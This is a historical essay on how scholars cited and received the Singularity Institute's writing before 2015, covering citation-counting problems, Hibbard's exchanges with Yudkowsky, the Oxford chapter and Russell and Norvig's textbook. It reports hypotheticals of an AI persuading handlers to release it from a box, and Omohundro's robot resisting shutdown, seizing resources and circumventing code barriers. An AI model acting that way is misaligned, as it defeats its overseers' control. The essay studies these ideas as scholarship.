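# How scholars cited and received the Singularity Institute's writing before 2015

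## What the institute published, and how its reception can be measured

The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence was a small American nonprofit concerned with what would happen if machines became smarter than people. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it in July 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins, and in January 2013 it was renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Before 2015, its staff published much of their writing directly on the web, without an outside editor or publisher. Some of that writing still reached scholarly books and papers. It is harder to establish how much did, and what scholars did with it, than it would be for a university department, because the usual ways of tracing influence depend on journals, fixed titles and reference lists.

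According to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, a secondary chronology, the institute's first stated purpose was to create "a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". By "Friendly" Yudkowsky meant an AI designed from the start to have, and to keep, goals that are good for humans. The aim later became more defensive. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2010), Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues wrote that the institute wanted to "reduce the risk of a catastrophe resulting from an intelligence explosion". The statistician I. J. Good had described such an explosion in 1965, when he suggested that machines able to design better machines would quickly leave human intelligence far behind.

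The institute moved from Atlanta to the San Francisco Bay Area in 2005. It ran a public conference, the Singularity Summit, from 2006 to 2012, and after its renaming it turned mainly to mathematical research. The economist Robin Hanson launched the blog Overcoming Bias in November 2006, and Yudkowsky wrote there before he set up LessWrong, a blog and discussion forum, in February 2009.

### The institute's output

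Yudkowsky's earliest works were long web documents that he revised and gave version numbers, like software. *Coding a Transhuman AI* began in 1998, before the institute existed, and had reached version 2.2.0 by September 2000. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, on how to design a benevolent AI, appeared in 2001, two months after version 0.9. In 2004 he published a shorter document on coherent extrapolated volition, the proposal that an AI should do what humanity would want if it knew more and thought better. The blogs followed, with several hundred posts by Yudkowsky alone. Conference and working papers became common only from about 2009, and numbered technical reports began in 2013.

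The publication list on MIRI's website has 70 articles from 2001 to 2014. The table sorts each article by its most formal version as of the end of 2014. A formal publication here is a journal article, book chapter or proceedings paper from an outside publisher.

| Form | 2001–2012 | 2013–2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Formal publication | 18 | 11 |
| Numbered institute report | 0 | 15 |
| Working paper, draft or technical note | 9 | 10 |
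| Preprint, conference paper with no proceedings listed, or another institute's report | 4 | 3 |
| Total | 31 | 39 |

These numbers are rough, partly because the list is incomplete. It omits individual blog posts, *Coding a Transhuman AI*, and Yudkowsky's 2003 introduction to Bayesian reasoning, and it skips one number in the 2013 series of reports. But it includes papers by research associates such as Bill Hibbard, and several that staff wrote with the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom.

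The figure is much smaller if only peer-reviewed work is counted. *Three new papers on AI risk* (2012), a LessWrong post, gives a total of five peer-reviewed publications by the institute's fellows and associates from 2000 to 2011. MIRI's list has 23 articles for the same years, 12 of them formal publications. The seven formal publications missing from the post's count are all papers from the proceedings of conferences on computing and philosophy. The post also predicted eight peer-reviewed publications for 2012. According to a later correction, eight did appear, but only four of them were ones the post had predicted. Publishers' delays had pushed the other four it had predicted into 2013 or later.

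A second list, the *AI risk bibliography (draft)* from spring 2012, covers one subject. It is an early version of a working paper that Luke Muehlhauser, then the institute's director, issued that year. Its 82 entries run from an 1863 newspaper piece by Samuel Butler to chapters still awaiting publication. Twenty of them are also on MIRI's list, allowing for changes of title. The institute published eight of the twenty, and six were still forthcoming. The draft includes a post from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel's personal blog but nothing from Overcoming Bias or LessWrong. This is a little surprising, because much of the institute's thinking first appeared on those two sites. It suggests that even the institute did not treat its blog posts as work that scholars ought to cite.

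### Kinds of reception

A scholarly text engages with a source when it states an argument from the source and tests, uses or develops it. For example, *Creating Friendly AI* examines how the psychology of an AI is likely to differ from that of a human. A philosopher writing about whether people could predict an advanced AI's behaviour might restate Yudkowsky's argument, find that it proves less than he thought, and rebuild it on a better premise. Hostile responses that do this kind of work also count as engagement, and some are among the most useful.

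A passing citation names the source as background without using or discussing its argument. The philosopher might open by saying that several authors have discussed machine minds, list Yudkowsky with six others, and never mention him again. In a dismissal, she rejects the source, or the kind of work it belongs to, with or without giving reasons. She could write that futurists' online speculation does not deserve a reply. If she gives a detailed rebuttal, the passage may count as both dismissal and engagement.

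Uncredited use is the hardest to establish. In a clear case, a scholar bases her paper on Yudkowsky's argument without mentioning him, and a surviving email shows her telling a colleague where she got it. Without the email or equally good evidence, we know only that the two texts are similar, and two people who have read Good's 1965 paper may well have the same thought independently.

An insider citation comes from someone with a tie to the institute, such as a staff member, an adviser, a co-author or a speaker at its events. It can take any of the forms above. If the philosopher who engages with *Creating Friendly AI* at length had spoken at the Singularity Summit the year before, her citation is an insider one. Her argument may be just as good, but her citation is weaker evidence that the writing could attract readers who had never met its author.

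To interpret a citation, one needs to know which document the scholar cited, in what form, for what purpose, and how close the scholar was to the institute. Yudkowsky's best-known formal publication, *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), is a chapter in a volume that Bostrom and Milan Ćirković edited for Oxford University Press. Because the chapter appeared in a book from a major academic press, we can infer fairly little from a citation of it about whether the same scholar would have cited a web page.

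### Why the counting is hard

Citation indexes count citations mainly from reference lists, so they can miss a work named only in a footnote or in the running text. Philosophers and lawyers do much of their citing in footnotes. Even careful authors sometimes leave a work out of the reference list by mistake. David Chalmers's 2010 paper on the singularity, for example, omits an institute report from its list.

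Citation totals also differ between indexes. Scientific American reported in 2025 that Google Scholar tracks citations in books and in preprints anywhere on the internet, and that Web of Science, Scopus and OpenAlex often give lower totals. The choice of index could change the total substantially for an organisation that published mostly on the web. Google Scholar also indexes only some forum posts, and it has to infer a page's title when the page lacks the tags that journals supply.

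Searching for citations by title is unreliable because the institute's titles kept changing. Yudkowsky first called coherent extrapolated volition "collective volition". A chapter listed in the 2012 draft bibliography as "The Singularity and Machine Ethics" was published as "Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics". Yudkowsky's *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI* (2011) is a six-page proceedings paper whose abstract refers readers to a longer version on the institute's website. MIRI lists the proceedings paper under a different title, "Complex Value Systems Are Required to Realize Valuable Futures", so a search for only one of the two titles will miss some citations.

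Publication dates are no more reliable. Yudkowsky (2002) described *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* as a chapter in a forthcoming book called *Real AI*. MIRI dates the chapter to 2007, when the book was called *Artificial General Intelligence*, but Yudkowsky's reference list in the 2011 paper dates that book to 2006. An index that matches citations by year and book title could easily treat these as separate works.

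*Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, the 2008 Oxford chapter, exists in still more forms: a web draft, the printed text, an abridgement called "Friendly Artificial Intelligence" in a later collection, and translations into at least five languages. A philosophy archive added a record for the chapter in December 2020 but listed no other versions.

The institute moved to a new web domain in February 2013, so links in older reference lists point to a site it has left. It also reissued old documents under its new name. The PDF of *Creating Friendly AI* has "Machine Intelligence Research Institute" under the author's name, although the text dates from 2001. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks* has the new name on its title page and the old one in its abstract. It lists six authors, while MIRI's list gives seven in a different order. Yudkowsky's (2008) web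 draft of the Oxford chapter has a 2007 copyright notice, but its acknowledgment of the institute's support uses the name adopted in 2013. Someone who checks a quotation from 2009 against the current page may be looking at a different text from the one the scholar read.

Blog posts pose the same problem. In late 2008 Hanson and Yudkowsky argued on Overcoming Bias about how fast an AI could improve itself. They reissued the exchange as a book in 2013, with corrections and added citations. A scholar who cites the book is citing a more respectable source than one who cites the posts, but is using much the same argument.

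Existing citation totals for these works are therefore rough. Springer's page for *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI* showed 21 citations in 2024, but that count covers only the short version. Working papers that never had a publisher have no such count. In June 2026, SciSpace, a website that aggregates records of papers, listed eight papers and 759 citations for Yudkowsky. MIRI lists 17 articles by him up to 2014 alone, so SciSpace's total probably omits more than half of his output. SciSpace also listed one MIRI researcher as two people, Benja Fallenstein with nine papers and Benya Fallenstein with four. It listed 26 papers and 945 citations for Joshua Fox, who has three articles on MIRI's list, so his total may well include a namesake's work.

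Even if all of these problems were fixed and every citation were found, there would still be no citation rate, because calculating one also requires the number of works that could have cited the institute, including those that did not.

Suppose, as an invented example, that scholars published 400 works on the future of AI before 2015, and that 20 became famous. Twelve of the famous works (60 percent) cite the institute, as do 19 of the other 380 (5 percent), so the rate for the whole field is 31 in 400, or just under 8 percent. A historian who read only the famous works would overstate that rate more than sevenfold. If she instead started from the institute's documents and found all 31 works that cite them, she could learn how those works used the material but could not calculate a rate, because she would not have found the other 369. If she widened the field to include 600 works on machine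 ethics, none of which cites the institute, the rate would fall to about 3 percent.

Most of the real cases documented in any detail involve famous works, such as a leading textbook, Chalmers's paper and Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). Although these cases are good evidence that a given kind of reception happened, they can't reliably show how common it was. For example, a count of the institute's entries in the bibliography of *Superintelligence* reflects what one author read, and he had written papers with the institute's staff.

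A citation rate based on the 2012 draft bibliography would largely measure how often the institute's acquaintances cited it. The compiler drew up the list without regard to who cited whom, and it includes 47 works that could have cited the institute, not counting the institute's own 20 entries and the 15 that appeared before it was founded. But at least 26 of the 47 are by people who at some point worked with the institute, wrote with its staff or spoke at its events, among them Goertzel, Hanson, Hibbard and Bostrom. Two lesser problems are that the compiler deliberately left out most of machine ethics and that the list stops in early 2012.

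## The first citations, 2000 to 2008

Some of the earliest scholarly citations of the institute's writing come from Nick Bostrom. His *Existential Risks* (2002) surveys the ways humanity could die out or permanently lose most of its potential. One is that programmers give the wrong goals to a superintelligence, a machine far more intelligent than any person. If they asked it to solve a mathematical problem, it might turn all the matter in the solar system into a computer to do so, killing the person who asked. Bostrom refers readers to "Friendly AI 0.9", the April 2001 version of *Creating Friendly AI*, for "further analysis". He cites it again in an appendix, where he mentions that a friendly superintelligence could one day act as a kind of world government.

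Bostrom makes both citations in passing, without discussing Yudkowsky's reasoning. The first is apt, though, because version 1.0 of *Creating Friendly AI* has much the same example, with the Riemann hypothesis as the problem. The version Bostrom cited was already out of date by 2002. He had presented an early form of his paper in April 2001, the month version 0.9 appeared, and probably never updated the reference. About 40 of the paper's 104 references give a web address, so a web page would not have stood out among his sources.

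Bostrom made more use of Yudkowsky's work a year later, in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003). The paper lists only ten references, and two are web documents by Yudkowsky. One is again *Creating Friendly AI*, which Bostrom dates to 2003 instead of 2001. He cites it for the claim that a superintelligence's top goal should be friendliness, but he leaves open what friendliness is and how to build it in, the questions Yudkowsky's document tries to answer.

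Bostrom also cites a page about the "AI box experiment". He argues that a superintelligence on an isolated computer, with only a text link to the outside, might talk its handlers into releasing it, and says there is "some preliminary experimental evidence" for this. The evidence was two role-playing sessions in 2002, in which Yudkowsky played the AI and a volunteer played the gatekeeper. According to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, the gatekeeper let the AI out both times. Yudkowsky did not publish the conversations, so nobody else could check how he had done it. Two private sessions seem too little to count even as preliminary evidence, but Bostrom uses the result to support an argument of his own, so this is engagement.

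Bostrom's 2003 paper also suggests asking a superintelligence how we would judge an outcome if we had thought about it for a very long time, with better memories and more intelligence. This is close to coherent extrapolated volition, but it probably wasn't borrowed from Yudkowsky, whose document on that proposal came out a year later, though the two men may have talked about the idea.

Bostrom was in touch with the institute's founders early on, and one of the three, Brian Atkins, commented on the 2002 paper. These citations therefore show how a sympathetic philosopher used the web documents, but little about how readers with no ties to the institute received them.

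The inventor Ray Kurzweil brought the work to far more readers in his popular book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). In his chapter on the dangers of new technology, he briefly describes Yudkowsky's attempt to work out how a self-improving AI could stay friendly, including the warning that its designers have to get it right the first time. His own view is that no method offers complete protection. Kurzweil wrote the book as an outsider, but he spoke at the first Singularity Summit the following year.

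J. Storrs Hall wrote about similar topics in *Beyond AI* (2007). The *AI risk bibliography (draft)* lists that book and four of Hall's papers, but this is not evidence that Hall drew on the institute's work. It also lists a 2008 conference paper by Thomas Blake, Bernd Carsten Stahl and N. B. Fairweather, "Robot ethics: Why 'Friendly AI' won't work". The title suggests that Yudkowsky's term had by then reached specialists in computer ethics, and that these three thought the idea would fail.

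### Hibbard's criticism of Friendly AI

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, was one of the institute's sharpest critics in 2003, though he later became a research associate of the institute. He had already published a rival proposal in *Super-intelligent Machines* (2001). Hibbard argued that laws could not keep a very intelligent machine safe, because laws are ambiguous and the machine would look for loopholes. He proposed giving it the right emotions instead. Engineers would first train simple machines to recognise happiness and unhappiness in human faces, voices and body language, then "hard-wire" the result into more powerful machines as what those machines valued.

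The proposal relies on reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and learns to favour those that bring more reward. In Hibbard's version, the reward is human happiness. He saw that a crude measure of happiness could go wrong. For example, a machine that maximised average happiness might raise the average by letting unhappy people die.

Hibbard (2003), in *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, made four complaints about *Creating Friendly AI* and the shorter guidelines that went with it:

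- Yudkowsky ignored politics. He had predicted that any regulations from Congress would be "completely unworkable", and trusted that the most advanced projects would have the brightest researchers. Hibbard replied that corporations and governments would own the largest computers, and would give their AIs the goals of profit and power unless a public movement forced them not to.
- The guidelines left words such as "valid", "good" and "mistaken" undefined, so a company could interpret them to suit itself.
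- Only an AI that was already superintelligent could apply Yudkowsky's definition of friendliness, because it required detailed knowledge of most human minds. Nothing specified which values would guide the AI until then.
- Yudkowsky's model of intelligence rested on Bayesian reasoning, the updating of probabilities as evidence comes in. Hibbard thought this important but insufficient without sensory experience and reinforcement learning.

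Yudkowsky (2003) replied to Hibbard within a day, in an email headed *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*. He partly accepted the criticisms about definitions and missing values, calling *Creating Friendly AI* "confessedly incomplete" and agreeing that the theory would not be finished until it specified how to teach the AI. He conceded nothing on politics, because he thought the danger was that someone would destroy the world by accident. He argued that anyone who understood AI well enough to give it a chosen set of values could just as easily give it values that represented humanity fairly, and that anyone who tried to build in a profit motive lacked the understanding to survive the attempt. He also rejected six assumptions that he thought lay behind Hibbard's politics, including that AIs are tools, that their power depends on the computing resources behind them, and that no single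 AI will improve itself fast enough to leave the rest behind.

His answer about learning was weaker. He compared "non-Bayesian reasoning" to a perpetual motion machine and held that reinforcement learning emerges from Bayesian reasoning. But Hibbard had said that Bayesian reasoning was not enough, not that he had found a non-Bayesian kind. Hibbard's point was reasonable for anyone trying to build a working system with limited computing power.

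The argument went on for weeks on two mailing lists. Ben Goertzel thought the key division was between people who expected a "hard takeoff", in which one AI improves itself very quickly, and people who expected gradual progress. In a message answering several people, Hibbard (2003) called Goertzel's comments a good starting point.

By the end of May, Yudkowsky had raised the objection for which people now remember the dispute, that a machine rewarded for signs of happiness could satisfy its goal with a pleasure drug, or with "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins". The system would appear to work until it had the power to replace people with mannequins, so its designers would get no warning. Hibbard (2003) replied the next day that an intelligent mind builds a model of the world and uses it to predict long-term effects. Such a model would connect human happiness with family,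 freedom, health and friends, and unhappiness with loneliness and drug addiction. He wrote that he valued the sound of happiness in his wife's voice, but it never occurred to him to replace her with a doll and a tape recording.

Hibbard assumed in his answer that a machine that understood human happiness would want to promote it. Yudkowsky worried that a machine rewarded for smiles would keep pursuing smiles, however well it understood what people wanted. He had the better argument on this point. Hibbard had a fair response, which was that the same objection would defeat any goal defined by something a machine can observe, and that the institute had avoided the problem only by not defining its own goal.

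Hibbard returned to the subject in *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory* (2005), after Yudkowsky put forward collective volition, the early name for coherent extrapolated volition. He called it an improvement and thought it had come close to his own proposal, since both would have an AI predict what would be good for people in the long run. But he wanted the AI to keep interacting with humanity, whereas Yudkowsky wanted it to compute an answer in advance, and he doubted that people's extrapolated wishes would converge on a single answer. He also noticed that Yudkowsky made fun of systems that read human emotions, yet relied on his own system to recognise human screams. Hibbard's weakest objection was to the institute's plan to prove mathematically that an AI's goals would not change. That objection drew on Roger Penrose's argument that Gödel's incompleteness theorem puts human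 minds beyond any consistent formal system, which most logicians reject.

Hibbard engaged seriously with the documents. He quoted them by section number, identified real gaps, and got his opponent to admit some of them. The exchange took place entirely in emails and on a university web page, so a search of citation indexes would probably miss it.

### The argument of the AI chapter

Yudkowsky wrote two chapters for the Oxford volume *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), of which *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* set out the institute's case. In a draft of that chapter, Yudkowsky (2006) wrote that there were "no existing major works to cite" on the subject. The institute's 2012 bibliography has 31 entries from 2005 or earlier, 29 of them by other people. Many are short or speculative and might not count as "major", but Hibbard had published a book in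 2002, and Yudkowsky had read an online version.

The chapter begins with anthropomorphism, the habit of expecting human qualities in nonhuman things. Yudkowsky explains the habit by evolution. If an organ needs ten genes to work, and only half the population carries each one, about one individual in 1,024 will have the complete organ, which is too few for natural selection to build on. Complex machinery therefore has to be nearly universal within a species, and all humans have much the same emotional equipment. We predict other people by imagining ourselves in their place. This works because they resemble us, but it fails for an AI, which need not resemble us. Knowing this in theory does not help much. In an experiment by Justin Barrett and Frank Keil, people who heard stories about an all-sensing computer called Uncomp still pictured it with human limits.

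Yudkowsky then asks the reader to imagine a map of all possible minds, on which humanity is a tiny circle. He argues that two AIs could differ more from each other than a person does from a petunia, so it makes little sense to ask what "AIs" in general will want.

He thinks people might be able to design an AI whose behaviour they understand, just as engineers can design a bridge that they know will carry a 30-ton truck, though they can't say whether an arbitrary heap of steel would. He worries that researchers will instead accumulate algorithms that work, without knowing why, and will believe on no good grounds that the result is friendly. He writes that ignorance of how to build a friendly AI is not deadly by itself, provided that people know they are ignorant.

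People also underestimate what intelligence can do. They think of the gap between a village idiot and Einstein, which is a small part of the range from amoeba to human. They associate intelligence with chess and mathematics, and forget that persuasion, planning and social skill also depend on the brain. Humans have no great claws or teeth, but they came to dominate other species by inventing weapons that no lion could have foreseen.

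An AI's power does not determine how it will use that power. Yudkowsky gives the example of someone who reasons that because a superintelligence could bake cheesecakes the size of cities, the future will be full of them. This reasoning omits whether the AI would have a motive to bake them. The argument applies to hopeful predictions as much as to frightening ones, since an AI that could cure every disease might have no interest in doing so. Two LessWrong editors, Vladimir_Nesov and Grognor, later created a wiki page for the cheesecake passage, titled *Giant Cheesecake Fallacy*.

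Yudkowsky describes two ways designers can fail to give an AI the right motive. In a philosophical failure, they choose a goal that would be bad even if the AI achieved it exactly. In a technical failure, the goal may be fine but the code does something else. He illustrates technical failure with a well-known, probably apocryphal story about US Army researchers who trained a neural network to detect camouflaged tanks. The network seemed to succeed, but the photographs with tanks had been taken on cloudy days and the others on sunny ones, so it had learned to recognise the weather. He then quotes Hibbard's 2001 plan to hard-wire the recognition of happiness, and asks whether a superintelligence built that way would fill the galaxy with molecular smiley faces.

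Later in the chapter, Yudkowsky compares Good's intelligence explosion to a nuclear chain reaction, which dies away if each fission causes slightly less than one further fission, but keeps growing once that number passes one, until something stops it. He argues that slow progress in AI research therefore doesn't guarantee that a finished AI would develop slowly. He also fears that cheaper computing would let people build powerful AI with less understanding, while doing nothing to make it friendly.

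If one AI could pull far ahead of everything else, the future would depend largely on its goals. Yudkowsky thought it hopeless to rely on every developer behaving well, and preferred plans that could work if a single capable team succeeded. That team would have to design for friendliness from the start, because nobody could add it at the last minute to a system built without it.

A reader can accept the early part of the argument without accepting all of it. The points about anthropomorphism and motive hold even if AI develops gradually. The case for concentrating on one careful team depends on a fast takeoff, which the chapter supports with analogies but no measurements.

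### The dispute over smiley faces

Hibbard saw the draft in June 2006 and objected to what it said about him. He wrote that he had never proposed a neural network like the Army's, and that a machine able to take over the galaxy could surely tell a human face from a molecular drawing of one. He had also changed his mind about hard-wiring.

In an email about his two draft chapters, Yudkowsky (2006) explained that the book's editors had asked him to name people who held the views he was criticising. He had wanted to quote a journal, because it seemed unfair to hold hasty emails to the same standard. He also replied that the AI would not inspect its code and hand it back if the code did the wrong thing, because "The AI *is* the code." He argued that a young AI would never have met the case of molecular smiley faces, so nobody would have corrected it, and by the time it could make them, it would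 be too powerful to correct.

In his next message, Hibbard (2006) pressed Yudkowsky to say which failure he meant. He argued that the AI would not endanger the galaxy if reinforcement learning could not produce intelligence, and asked why, if it could, the AI would be bad only at recognising faces. Hibbard gave up the hard-wiring and asked Yudkowsky to quote a 2004 paper instead, in which the AI keeps learning to recognise people and their happiness, guided by whether those people agree. He also set out a stronger version for Yudkowsky to attack, in which the AI would recognise emotions as well as any human, treat a death as the worst possible unhappiness, and give more weight to misery than to joy.

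This improved on the 2001 plan, and Yudkowsky dismissed it too quickly when he wrote that he saw "no relevant difference" between the two. The main difficulty remained that an AI whose reward depends on people's agreement has a reason to influence what they agree to, and Hibbard's public answer did not address it. *Reply to AIRisk* (Hibbard 2006) again called it contradictory to imagine an AI that was both brilliant and unable to recognise a face, and accused Yudkowsky of preferring drama to reason.

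Yudkowsky kept the 2001 quotation and later listed the 2004 paper beside it in his references. He used the quotation again in a 2008 blog post, *Magical Categories*, arguing that it was not a straw man because Hibbard had published it in a peer-reviewed journal. The claim about peer review was inaccurate, or at least too strong, because Hibbard's text appeared in *Computer Graphics* and its opening lines describe it as a column.

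In the 2006 exchange, Yudkowsky wrote that he no longer held the ideas in *Creating Friendly AI* and would be "rightly offended" if anyone presented them as his current approach. Scholars who relied on the document after that date were citing a position he had given up, although they could not have learned this from a reference list.

### Who used the chapters and the Bayes essay

The first scholarly citations of the AI chapter came from philosophy and AI. Bostrom (2009), writing on the future of humanity, cites "Yudkowsky 2007" for the possibility that superintelligent machines will decide whether we have a future. This is probably the chapter, given the date on its web draft, but the citation is a passing one, and Bostrom was one of the book's editors. A more independent citation appeared the same year in the leading AI textbook.

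Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, both on the institute's staff, cited the chapter in a paper for the claim that letting an AI learn its goals from reward and punishment might be no easier than writing the goals down. In the same passage they cited *Creating Friendly AI* for the term "Friendly AI", years after Yudkowsky had moved on from that work. Hibbard, whose proposal the chapter had attacked, replied in *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI* that the passage was "overly pessimistic about machines learning human values".

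Yudkowsky's other chapter, "Cognitive Biases Potentially Affecting Judgment of Global Risks", is about errors people make when they think about disasters. For instance, many people care little more about saving 200,000 birds than about saving 2,000, and most are too confident in their own estimates. In the AI chapter, Yudkowsky called this subject "settled science", for which one need only quote the literature. In a 2013 article on existential risk in the journal *Global Policy*, Bostrom quoted the biases chapter's observation that people who would never hurt a child can talk quite calmly about human extinction. This was Yudkowsky's own observation, not one of the experimental results he was summarising.

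Researchers may typically use review chapters this way. A risk researcher needs to cite Yudkowsky's chapter only for what he added. If she wants to mention overconfidence, she has good reason to cite the psychologists who measured it, even if she first read about them in his chapter.

His 2003 web essay on Bayes' theorem has the same disadvantage and is also informal. It teaches the theorem by working out the chance that a woman who tests positive at a screening has breast cancer. The answer in its example is only about 7.8 percent. Doctors often guess a much higher figure, so the essay would suit a medical course well.

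It is unclear how often teachers of medicine or statistics cited the essay, or whether they cited it more readily than AI researchers cited the institute's other work. The theorem is centuries old and the screening problem was already familiar in research on medical judgment, so authors could cite textbooks and journal articles instead. If lecturers gave students a link to the essay, that use would not appear in citation records.

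## The leading AI textbook and the machine ethics literature, 2009

In 2009 the institute's ideas reached a much larger academic audience through the third edition of *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, a textbook by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and Peter Norvig, Google's director of research. According to the LessWrong post *AGI and Friendly AI in the dominant AI textbook*, 1,200 universities used the textbook.

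In their first chapter, Russell and Norvig introduce artificial general intelligence (AGI), the search for a single method that can learn and act in any environment. They add that guaranteeing "that what we create is really Friendly AI" is also a concern, citing Yudkowsky's chapter in the Oxford volume and "The Basic AI Drives", a conference paper by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, both from 2008.

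They return to the subject in section 26.3, "The Ethics and Risks of Developing Artificial Intelligence", which lists six risks:

1. People might lose their jobs to automation.
2. People might have too much leisure time, or too little.
3. People might lose their sense of being unique.
4. Someone might use AI for undesirable ends.
5. Nobody might be accountable for what AI systems do.
6. The success of AI might mean the end of the human race.

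The first five get a paragraph or two each, and the last gets three and a half pages.

Russell and Norvig see three ways the sixth could happen. An AI might misjudge the state of the world, as when a missile defence system mistakenly detects an attack and launches a counterattack. Its designers might give it the wrong utility function, the measure of an outcome's value that the AI tries to maximise. For example, an AI told to minimise human suffering might kill everyone, since people find ways to suffer even in paradise. Finally, an AI that learns might become something its designers never intended. Russell and Norvig call this the most serious case and give it the most space.

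Under this third heading, Russell and Norvig first quote Good's 1965 passage on the intelligence explosion, including his condition that the machine must be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". A commenter on the LessWrong post noticed that the institute's Summit website had left that condition out. Russell and Norvig then cover Vernor Vinge, the roboticist Hans Moravec, Kurzweil and Asimov's laws of robotics before they reach Yudkowsky and Omohundro.

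For Yudkowsky's views on Friendly AI, the textbook cites the Oxford chapter and none of the institute's reports or blog posts. The chapter was the obvious choice because it was new and the most formal statement of his case.

### Mechanism design, and whether Yudkowsky proposed it

Russell and Norvig begin their account of Yudkowsky's chapter by writing that designers should build in friendliness from the start, while recognising that their designs may be flawed and that the machine will learn and evolve. This is mostly right. Yudkowsky thought friendliness could not be added at the last minute, and he opened the chapter by warning that people would "conclude too early that they understand" AI. But Russell and Norvig define friendliness too narrowly, as "a desire not to harm humans". An AI with only that desire could satisfy it by doing nothing, whereas Yudkowsky wanted one whose goals were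 good for people.

Their next sentence is a bigger problem. It begins "Thus the challenge is one of mechanism design" and recommends evolving AI systems "under a system of checks and balances".

Mechanism design is a branch of economics that looks for rules under which self-interested people will produce a good result. Suppose a seller takes sealed bids for a painting, sells it to the highest bidder, and charges only the second-highest bid. A collector who values the painting at $100 has no reason to bid anything else, even if he is willing to lie about its value. If he bids $80 and a rival bids $90, he misses a painting he could have had for $90. If he bids $120 and the rival bids $110, he wins but pays $10 more than the painting is worth to him. Applying this approach to AI would mean setting rules under which several systems with different goals behave well together, even if some of the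 goals are bad.

Yudkowsky's chapter does not propose checks and balances. He concentrated on the goals of a single AI, because he thought one might become so much more capable than the others that nothing could restrain it. His position is much closer to the end of the textbook's sentence, where the aim is utility functions that "remain friendly in the face of such changes".

One reader of the LessWrong post noticed the discrepancy and asked who was misreading whom. Someone replied that the paragraph made more sense as an introduction for students than as an attempt to get every term technically right. The first reader answered that Russell and Norvig had already spent five pages on mechanism design (section 17.6) and that every American student learns about checks and balances in high school. On this view, Russell and Norvig had misread Yudkowsky or were quietly disagreeing with him.

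The first reader had the better argument, since Russell and Norvig clearly knew what mechanism design was. A milder explanation is that they never meant to credit the second sentence to Yudkowsky. They introduce the first with "He asserts" but begin the second with "Thus", so the second may be their own conclusion.

The reader also thought the textbook's idea was better than Yudkowsky's, and favoured a coalition of humans and machines. Another commenter asked whether several machines really differed much from one machine with a different internal design. The reader answered that a single dominant AI would have to defeat any rogue AI, whereas a coalition could admit it as a member. But the coalition's goals would also shift as members gained or lost power. Yudkowsky could have called that a serious defect, because a coalition that began friendly might not stay friendly.

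Few others seem to have noticed the problem. An archived copy of the Wikipedia article *Friendly artificial intelligence* quoted the textbook's passage, including the part about mechanism design, as a description of Yudkowsky's idea. The institute reprinted the passage on its website in 2013. MIRI's *Russell and Norvig on Friendly AI* welcomed "such mainstream academic exposure" for the institute's work and didn't mention that part of the account was wrong.

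Russell and Norvig also argue that an AI should not have a fixed utility function. If someone in 1800 had built a very powerful AI with the morals of the time, they write, it would now be fighting to bring back slavery and abolish women's right to vote. Bailey (2007) reported in *Will Super Smart Artificial Intelligences Keep Humans Around As Pets?* that Yudkowsky had used a similar example at the institute's 2007 Singularity Summit, asking the audience to imagine AIs that had the ancient Greeks' values and would surely have vetoed a civilisation that outlawed slavery and gave women rights.

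There is no evidence that Norvig borrowed the examples of slavery and women's rights from Yudkowsky. He may have, since he spoke at the same event, but they are probably the first cases most people would think of. The textbook also describes an AI that takes over the Earth's resources to work on the Riemann hypothesis. *Creating Friendly AI* has a similar example, but Russell and Norvig credit the idea to the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky.

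The textbook strictly counts as an insider citation because Norvig had spoken at a Summit, but the tie was weak. Bailey reported that Norvig used his talk to question whether progress was speeding up, pointing out that the world economy had grown at a fairly steady rate for a century. Russell never spoke at a Summit. The textbook is therefore still among the better evidence that the chapter could interest AI researchers outside the institute's circle.

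### Omohundro's chess robot

Omohundro was much closer to the institute. According to a post on his website, *The Singularity Summit 2007*, he was on its advisory board that year and spoke at the conference. He posted *The Basic AI Drives* (2007) on the same site in November, and it appeared in the proceedings of the first AGI conference in February 2008. He gave a ten-minute version in Memphis that March and published the transcript as *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro 2009).

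He argues that almost any sufficiently powerful AI would develop certain "drives", whatever its goal or design. His example is a robot that only wants to play chess. It would try to stop anyone from turning it off, because then it would play no more games. It would also try to get more computers and energy to help it play, and it would have no reason to care whom it hurt in the process. He compares the robot to "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess".

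The robot would also try to improve itself, because a better algorithm would help in every future game. Omohundro doubts that its designers could stop it. If they blocked access to its code, it would treat the barrier as a problem to solve. If they made it averse to changing its own code, it might build another machine to do the forbidden computing.

Self-improvement should make such a system more rational in the economist's sense. Omohundro imagines someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. That person could travel in circles forever, spending time and energy without being better off. Competition pushes people and animals to correct such weaknesses, but only those a rival is currently exploiting. An AI that could examine its own structure would have a reason to look for all of them.

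Omohundro argues that an AI would also protect its goals. An AI that loves books would not want to become one that burns them, because it would judge the change by its current goals. He allows some odd exceptions, including one he credits to Carl Shulman, in which an AI might give itself a desire for revenge and reveal it to rivals to deter them from attacking. The institute later published Shulman's own report on the drives, which the bibliography *Basic AI drive* dates to 2010.

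The argument is convincing for a machine that makes plans about the whole world and whose only goal is chess. It does not apply to an ordinary chess program, which evaluates only moves on a board and has no way to represent being switched off. Russell and Norvig make this distinction a little less clear when they write that, for Omohundro, "even an innocuous chess program could pose a risk to society". But they soon add that a program needs safeguards if it has "the capability to learn and alter itself", which restores most of the missing condition.

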